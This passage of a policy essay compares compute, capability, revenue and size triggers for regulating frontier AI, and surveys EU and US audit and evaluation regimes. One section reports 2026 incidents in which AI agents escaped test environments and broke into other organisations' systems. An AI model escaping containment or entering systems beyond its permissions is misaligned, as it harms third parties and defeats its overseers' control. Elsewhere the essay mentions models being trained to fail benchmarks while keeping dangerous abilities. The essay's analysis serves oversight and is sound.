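They also think a compute trigger is hard to game. With a given algorithm, a developer that stays under the trigger by training with less compute gets a weaker model, which is probably less dangerous too. A capability trigger is easier to game, in their view, because a developer can train its model to fail the benchmark while keeping the dangerous ability.

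### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. She notes that the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Better data and training methods can make up for much of the difference in compute. She adds that researchers forecast loss much better than they forecast particular abilities, so nobody can justify setting a threshold at 10^26 rather than some other number.

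BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so comparing them gives good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide among models of the same age.

Hooker's example of gaming is harder to answer. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer could keep such data just under half of the training data and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. An auditor could confirm both the share of biological data and the compute, but the model might still be very good at biology. Hooker sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

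She would replace the fixed number with a dynamic threshold that picks out the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year on an index of several measures. The Center for Data Innovation has since asked for a similar changing federal definition, based on relevant capabilities. A dynamic threshold wouldn't go out of date so quickly, but it would cover the same share of models however many were dangerous. If developers released 200 models in a year, the top 5 per cent would be ten models, whether none of the 200 was dangerous or fifty were. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on other developers' models.

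Dean Ball objected to compute thresholds on economic grounds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Compute costs money, so companies already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Banking rules based on a bank's size differ because companies generally want to grow. Ball sees only two options for regulators. If they raise the threshold to keep up with the largest developers, smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

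Ball also borrows an idea from the political scientist James C. Scott, who described how states impose simple measures on a complicated world so that they can administer it. Compute appeals to officials because it is such a measure, but being easy to read doesn't make it the right one to use.

Cohere, an AI company whose research arm Hooker then headed, made much the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company warned that thresholds could direct scrutiny to the wrong models and draw safety staff away from present harms. Cohere builds language models, so it has a commercial interest in where such thresholds are set.

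### Replies and later work

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute filter, every new model would need testing, which many start-ups couldn't afford. It says that user numbers and spending correlate even less closely with performance than compute does, and notes that regulators can measure many of the alternatives only after release. It also argues that a secret training run is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government. That is plausible for a whole run, but less so when a company slightly understates its compute to stay just under the threshold.

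*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if passing a threshold only obliges a developer to register a model, the worst result is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody registers.

Those models have become a more serious worry since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released that September which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Such models do better with more time to reason about an answer, and training compute doesn't include that time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the extra reasoning might make a model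 below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Regulators could also count the compute used for answers, but then the same model would be above or below the threshold depending on how each customer used it.

The claim that evasion weakens a model is also less convincing than it was. Developers can use distillation to train a comparably able model with substantially less compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

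How easily outsiders can check an input depends partly on how developers work. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track leading developers because large-scale pre-training used huge amounts of scarce chips and energy. If more progress comes from other methods, compute may become both less relevant and harder to check.

False alarms may also become more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. A notification may take little effort, but someone at the regulator has to read it.

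The relevance objection also applies to capability triggers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capabilities are themselves a proxy for risk, and that thresholds based on them often neglect outside factors such as who might attack. For example, a model that writes malicious software is more dangerous if hospitals run unpatched computers, even though its test scores are the same.

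In light of the later work, compute is still a reasonable way to decide whom a regulator should question first. There is much less support for leaving a model alone because its compute is low. False confidence would do the most harm in the second case, because people might take a confirmed figure below the threshold as evidence that the model is safe.

### Revenue, users and company size

Checkability can't be the only criterion, because an input can be easy to check and still be a poor measure of what a model can do. Revenue is one example. Companies already keep accounts, auditors examine them, and tax authorities have their own reasons to check them. But one company might earn $2 billion from a harmless customer-service chatbot, while a start-up with no sales trains a model that can find unknown security flaws.

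California uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. Even so, its legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

User counts are somewhat more relevant, since a fault in a model with 200 million users can do more damage than the same fault in a model with 2,000. Heim and Koessler note that the EU AI Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that statistics on use may measure risk well but be difficult to collect. The developer holds the records and has to decide how to count a person with three accounts, or an app that passes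 on questions from a million people. User counts also arrive too late for a trigger that should fire before release, and they don't reflect the harm that a single user, such as a terrorist who gets help with a weapon, could do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless want the law to pick out companies by size. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Under their rule, the law also wouldn't have to define when an altered model becomes a new one.

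A developer might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that it would be obvious among so few companies. They have more difficulty with the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies far behind the frontier. In that case, they say, size-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough.

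Spending on general-purpose AI research is harder to check than revenue. Many companies report research spending, but a regulator would have to separate general-purpose AI from the rest, and no auditor can confirm money that a company only plans to spend. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) took the opposite view on size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), they cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, because these might miss important companies, and they thought training compute might be the most attractive option.

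The disagreement is partly about what the trigger is for. Size is a sensible way to decide which companies must keep records and answer questions, but it can't show that a particular model needs stronger safeguards at a given time.

### How much honesty a better input needs

Suppose developers have trained 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. With a compute trigger, which is easier to check, a regulator would identify seven of the ten and wrongly flag 20 harmless models. With a capability trigger, which is more relevant to the danger, it would identify nine and wrongly flag five, provided that developers reported their results honestly.

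| Trigger | Dangerous models identified | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| Capability, all dangerous results reported honestly | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Capability, 78% reported honestly | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Capability, half reported honestly | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

If h is the share of dangerous results that developers report honestly, the capability trigger identifies 9h dangerous models on average. The two triggers miss equally many when:

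9h = 7, so h ≈ 0.78

If developers report more than 78 per cent of dangerous results honestly, the capability trigger misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms. Below 78 per cent, it misses more dangers but still flags 15 fewer harmless models, so the regulator has to weigh one error against the other. If the regulator considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the capability trigger is still better as long as developers report more than about 69 per cent of dangerous results honestly. If it considers a missed danger 100 times as bad, that figure rises to about 76 per cent.

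A sincere but wishful reading counts as a false report here, because it gives the regulator the same wrong result. The calculation also assumes that every compute report is accurate. If only nine in ten were, the regulator would identify 6.3 dangerous models on average with the compute trigger, and the other trigger would need only 70 per cent honesty to match that.

Partial checks also help. If developers honestly reported only 60 per cent of dangerous results, a regulator that exposed 44 per cent of the false reports would bring the capability trigger level with the compute trigger. These figures are averages, however. If the developers who hid their results also had the most dangerous models, the honesty rate would have to be higher than 78 per cent for the capability trigger to match compute.

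### What would deter a false report

The rate of honesty depends partly on what developers expect to happen if they lie. A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the false report, F is the fine, and G is what the developer gains by lying. If the gain is €100 million and the fine is €600 million, p must exceed one in six, or about 17 per cent. If the regulator can also take back the gain, the developer risks losing €700 million, and p need only exceed about 14 per cent.

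Many fines are too small to deter a lie worth €100 million. At the EU AI Act's maximum rate of 3 per cent, only a developer with an annual turnover of at least €20 billion could be fined €600 million. A developer with a turnover of €500 million faces at most €15 million, which wouldn't deter it from such a lie even if detection were certain. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't either.

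The probability of proof depends heavily on the input. A regulator with billing records and energy data might well have a 17 per cent chance of proving that a compute figure is false. It would have much less chance of proving that a company didn't believe its own claim that its model's help to novices fell short of "meaningful". If that chance were 1 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €10 billion.

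Fines also do little to prevent motivated reading, because a team that believes its own result doesn't think it is taking a risk. A heavy fine might make the team more careful, or it might lead the company's lawyers to advise against running the test.

### Catastrophe bonds and missile launchers

Insurers have faced a similar choice of trigger when selling catastrophe bonds, which protect them against disasters such as large hurricanes. Investors put, say, $200 million into a separate account and receive high interest. If a disaster meets the bond's terms within three years, the insurer gets some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back. The terms may refer to a measured event, such as wind speed at a certain place, or to the insurer's own losses.

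When a catastrophe bond's payment depends on a measured event, investors can easily check the measurement, and the insurer can't influence the weather. But the payment may not match the damage, a problem insurers call basis risk. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the government's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure readings did not meet its terms. A bond tied to the insurer's own losses matches the damage much better, but investors have to trust the insurer's claims records. They may also worry that the insurer will cover riskier houses or settle claims generously at their expense.

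Investors buy both kinds of bond, and those tied to the insurer's losses make up much of the market. Investors will accept a less checkable trigger if the bond pays enough interest and they get enough access to the insurer's accounts. This supports treating checkability as one benefit among several rather than as a requirement.

The comparison fails in two ways. Investors choose their basis risk and earn interest for it, but the public neither chooses the risk that a dangerous model will fall below a compute threshold nor gets compensated for it. Developers can also change how they train models to stay below the threshold, whereas no one can change a hurricane's wind speed.

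Arms control is closer in that respect, because the parties can adapt to the rule. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range ballistic missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines). Each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Counting warheads would have required inspectors to examine the missiles, which neither side was ready to allow.

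The launcher count gave two governments that deeply distrusted each other a limit they could both check, but it left them free to put several warheads on each missile. With three warheads per missile instead of one, a hundred silos held 300 warheads, and satellite images still showed a hundred silos. Both sides added warheads this way on a large scale during the 1970s. Later treaties also limited warheads and provided for on-site inspections.

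This history supports using a crude input when rivals would not believe a better one. It also illustrates the relevance objection, since the number of warheads per missile rose much as capability per operation does in AI. But satellites could count silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build, while they can't show what a data centre is calculating. The two governments also mainly wanted rough equality, so a few uncounted launchers would hardly have mattered, whereas a single unnoticed AI model might.

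### Guidance, accountability and reassurance

How much checkability should count depends on what the trigger is for. A sincere company that wants to know when to stop and add safeguards should choose the most relevant input it can get, including private tests and the opinions of its own virologists. In the invented case, its honesty would be close to 100 per cent, so the capability trigger would clearly be better. The company should still let colleagues outside the team recheck the result, because sincere people make mistakes and repeat tests whose results they dislike. But a company can change its management or run short of money, and a trigger that worked only because the people in charge were sincere may then stop working.

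Someone who wants to hold a company to account needs an input that a third party can prove even if the company objects. Because proof matters most for this purpose, a precise but less relevant input may be more useful than a vague one that concerns the danger directly. Laws that penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks make such inputs harder to get, because developers that expect to be punished for missing a clear threshold have a reason to write a vague one.

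Companies need to know that their competitors aren't using easier triggers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others will feel pressure to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring them, and companies would be free to set stricter ones. They quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

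For this purpose the inputs have to be comparable as well as checkable, and at present they often aren't comparable. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach one and not the other.

They try to convert both into expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises by $25 million, to $45 million.

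A rival could check that multiplication in seconds, but not whether the model would lead to 500 more attacks. Anterola and colleagues say their own values for cyberattacks are illustrative assumptions. Their starting figure for worldwide damage from cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For automated AI research, they base the threshold on how fast AI is progressing rather than on estimated harm, which they say already covers the wording of all three leading companies. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number. Companies that want to reassure one another about biological weapons may only be able to confirm that each has run the same tests.

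## Trigger designs and institutions that let outsiders check more

A law can combine an input that outsiders can check with one that closely follows the danger. It can use a compute figure to decide which models to examine and a capability test to decide what their developers must do. It can also presume that a model with a high compute figure is highly capable until its developer shows otherwise. Both designs work only if someone outside the company can see the model and the records behind the figures, and several governments and companies have begun to arrange this access.

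### A compute filter followed by a test

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select models for regulatory scrutiny and tests to decide which safeguards those models need. For example, if the law set the filter at 10^25 FLOP, a developer planning to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the regulator before training, even if nobody had shown that the model would be dangerous.

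If the developer said nothing, the regulator would only have to show that the run passed 10^25, so rough evidence would be enough. For example, the chips might have run at 40 per cent utilisation while the regulator cautiously assumed 20. Its estimate from cloud records would still be 1.5 × 10^25.

Once the model exists, evaluators test it. Suppose they find that it can break into well-defended computer systems but gives novices no more help with pathogens than a search engine does. The developer must then restrict the model's hacking abilities but needn't add biological safeguards.

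Heim and Koessler would let the law require precautionary safeguards from every model that passes the filter, even before testing is finished, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. A developer that wants to drop the safeguards then has to produce evidence that they aren't needed. Without such a requirement, someone has to show that the model is dangerous before any safeguards apply, and the developer gains from delay.

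They would count only pre-training compute at the filter. When they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning used little compute, and developers did it so often that recounting each time seemed impractical. A figure for one large training run is easier to check than a running total, but it leaves out the compute-heavy training in step-by-step reasoning that developers have added since then.

### A presumption the developer can rebut

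In the EU, the same model would count as a model with systemic risk from the start. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer's notification must estimate the model's compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Article 52 of the AI Act lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. If it forecasts, for example, that the model will score 60 per cent on a benchmark where the leading models score 85, it should submit that forecast. The Commission also strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. Companies often keep these details secret, but the chance of an exemption gives the developer a reason to show them to a regulator.

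The developer must produce the evidence, and the Commission asks whether it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count as evidence, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to refuse, it sends the developer a draft decision, and the developer may respond. If the Commission agrees, the duties stop, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the evidence turns out to be misleading.

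A rebuttal relies on low test scores, which are the hardest for outsiders to confirm. Before training ends, it may rely only on forecasts. The standard also moves, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model can therefore fall behind its rivals while remaining just as useful to a hacker.

| Question | Filter, then test | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|
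| Did training compute pass the line? | The developer reports it; the regulator must prove it if the developer doesn't | The same |
| Does the model need the stricter duties? | Tests decide | Yes, unless the developer proves that it is an exception |
| What if the evidence is inconclusive? | No safeguards, unless precautionary ones already apply | The duties stay |
| What about a model below the line? | Nobody has to test it | The Commission may designate it, but must make the case |

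The EU system uses parts of both designs. The presumption determines who must test, and the test results then help determine which safeguards are appropriate.

The rule for inconclusive evidence can greatly change how many models safeguards cover. In the previous section's invented population of 100 models, the compute trigger flagged seven of the ten dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. Suppose tests give a clear answer for two-thirds of those 27 models, and that clear answers are wrong as often as the honest capability results in that example. If the regulator must prove danger, safeguards will cover about 4.2 dangerous models and 0.7 harmless ones. If developers must prove safety, safeguards will cover about 6.5 dangerous models and 7.4 harmless ones. Neither rule covers the three dangerous models that the trigger missed because their compute was too low.

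### Below the line, and where to draw it

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, under its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission would first have to establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines, such a model is normally trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so it would have to qualify as an exception. The Commission also has to find such models itself, because developers don't have to notify it of models below the notification threshold. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

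*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order attached any obligation to the compute a model uses to answer questions, which leaves another gap. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some risky low-compute models, and suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users, to catch widely used models.

Many critics think the EU threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to move the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

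The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and reported that work on the criteria for systemic risk had become less urgent. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. The Commission still hadn't committed to updating it. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave 10^25 as the threshold in force.

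A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude the invented model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though that model can break into well-defended systems. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and any evidence that models just above it do little harm as a reason to raise it. The case for 10^26 is strongest if the Commission is willing to designate dangerous models below it, but the Commission had put aside work on the criteria for doing so.

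### What the Commission can demand

The institutions that give outsiders access differ in which inputs they cover and who gets to see them.

| Institution | What outsiders can examine | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests and evaluations | Compute records, models, tests and internal documents | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| Illinois audits | Whether the developer carried out the assessments it promised | An auditor the developer hires |
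| California's SB 813, as proposed | A developer's handling of risk | Private bodies approved by the state |
| California's AB 1405, as proposed | The auditors themselves | The state and the public |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | An external auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal records and staff | Evaluators working inside the company |

The EU has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can require documents, and that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 also allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic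 risk.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can request for an evaluation, including source code, the model's weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can have the same access as any employee, or more, and the developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation.

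Evaluators with access to the weights could fine-tune a model to see whether a low score reflected poor elicitation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what evaluators do, so that test questions stay secret. For compute, access to the source code might show whether a chip was repeating calculations or doing work that counts. For expert judgments, evaluators could examine the evidence the company's staff relied on.

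The AI Office sent its first requests within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler represents AI providers and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

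Incidents during the summer raised more questions. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission can fine a company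 for a misleading answer, but fines won't help it learn about incidents the company itself has missed.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations would probably begin that month or in January, but the Commission had not announced any. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the earlier requests an investigation, but a request may not lead to one.

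It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model's release. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts apply the Act no more broadly than that, the Commission may struggle to evaluate a model that a company uses internally and keeps under control, even if it is the company's most capable model.

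The Commission also needs somewhere to run its tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for this and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### American audits and the White House accord

The annual audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 should expose a company that skipped a promised test or left a bad result out of its published summary. But if the company ran a weak test, the auditor doesn't have to run a better one.

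Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for private verifiers that test models directly, using their own methods. Under this approach, which Fathom has promoted for two years, governments license the verifiers and set the safety standards. A bipartisan draft of a federal law, published in June 2026, would have such organisations monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. An organisation that found an imminent threat would tell the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

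California's SB 813 proposed a similar system in 2025. The state would approve private bodies to certify developers' safety measures, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers would therefore have a reason to let outsiders in, but the certifying bodies would also have a reason to compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct and rules on conflicts of interest.

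Neither California bill became law in 2025. In June 2026, Fathom named Virginia and Connecticut as the states that had acted on licensed verification. Virginia had ordered a study, and Connecticut had authorised a voluntary trial.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor might still obtain useful access, but a company could refuse to answer the auditor's questions without breaking any law.

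### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei was calling for had been European law since August 2025. Virkkunen describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the EU AI Act. But an embedded evaluator would see considerably more than most outside testers do.

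The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could check inputs that a test of the finished model can't reveal. For example, they could compare a productivity index with the records behind it, or see how a company got from a staff survey to its determination.

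METR's work at Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's commitment, is the best evidence so far that such access helps. METR found that acceleration had been understated, and that finding depended on data about unreleased models.

The terms for placing evaluators inside companies are still unsettled. On 27 November, the AI Office published its call for a workshop in January 2027. The office asks how long evaluators should stay, who should settle disputes over access, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact a report. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with the company. An evaluator who spends a year among the staff may come to share their assumptions, even without pressure.

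### Whistleblowers and false statements

A regulator can sometimes catch a false input without measuring anything. If a company reports that its model never scored above 80 per cent, one email showing a score of 86 per cent is enough to disprove the report. Laws can make such evidence more likely to surface by protecting the people who have it.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating when staff responsible for managing the most serious risks report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Staff in other roles have to rely on the state's general protections for people who report illegal conduct.

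The EU has opened channels for reporting directly to the regulator. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies might notice, for example, that a model does things its documentation rules out.

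Penalties for false statements work best when the regulator asks a precise question. If it asks for every score from every run of a named test, leaving out a run makes the answer incomplete, and an employee who remembers that run can report the omission. This gives the regulator a better chance of proving a lie, which makes fines a stronger deterrent. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so someone who leaves a company in 2029 could still expose a false answer given in 2026.

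### Who pays the auditor

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but this only partly removes an auditor's reason to favour the developer that pays it, because the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. Fathom makes the same complaint about OpenAI's policy proposal, under which developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator.

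There is good experimental evidence that such changes work, though it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

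The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve by itself. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a judgment about uplift, so independent payment may help most where the input is already fairly easy to check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer or another provider in at least the previous twelve months.

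### Too few evaluators

Strict independence rules make skilled evaluators even harder to find, because many people who know these models well have recently worked with a company that builds them. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and can keep a standing list of others, but advising a regulator takes much less time than testing a model.

The workload could grow quickly. The forecast cited in the previous section was 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If a proper evaluation took five people two months, testing each model once would take almost 140 person-years. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the forecast to 81 models and the work to just under 70 person-years. The few hundred specialists now in non-profits and government institutes could manage either workload, but not if every substantial update needed another evaluation.

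This is a practical reason to start with a filter that takes little work to apply, and to do the most thorough audits where the danger seems greatest. Brundage and colleagues also suggest an accreditation scheme and legal protection for good-faith auditors, which might attract more people. Training them will still take time, and AI companies can usually pay them more.

### Trade secrets, hazards and hidden findings

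Developers have sound reasons to limit access, because they need to protect trade secrets and hazardous test material. Each extra person with access to a model's weights also gives a thief another way to steal them.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled conditions. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on its premises, or have an AI system summarise them for the rest of the team. The EU's experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security procedures, and the Commission considers their security arrangements before it appoints them.

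The Commission has the power to switch off logging, which can help keep a developer from learning evaluators' secret questions, but the developer may then fail to notice a thief using an evaluator's account. Testing inside the Commission's own secure environment would avoid some of this conflict, although the developer would have to trust the Commission's security.

Confidentiality also means the public often can't see the findings. Under the EU rules, the Commission normally keeps trade secrets out of anything it publishes, though it can disclose information if there is an overriding interest. Some outsiders may hear more. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office described its enforcement work to the Act's Advisory Forum, whose two chairs come from a civil society group and an AI company.

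Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version.

Evaluators could also publish their terms of engagement and list the access they requested but didn't get. The AI Office has put both ideas forward for discussion. If evaluators report that a company refused to provide its training logs, readers know not to treat its compute figure as confirmed, and the company's secrets stay private.
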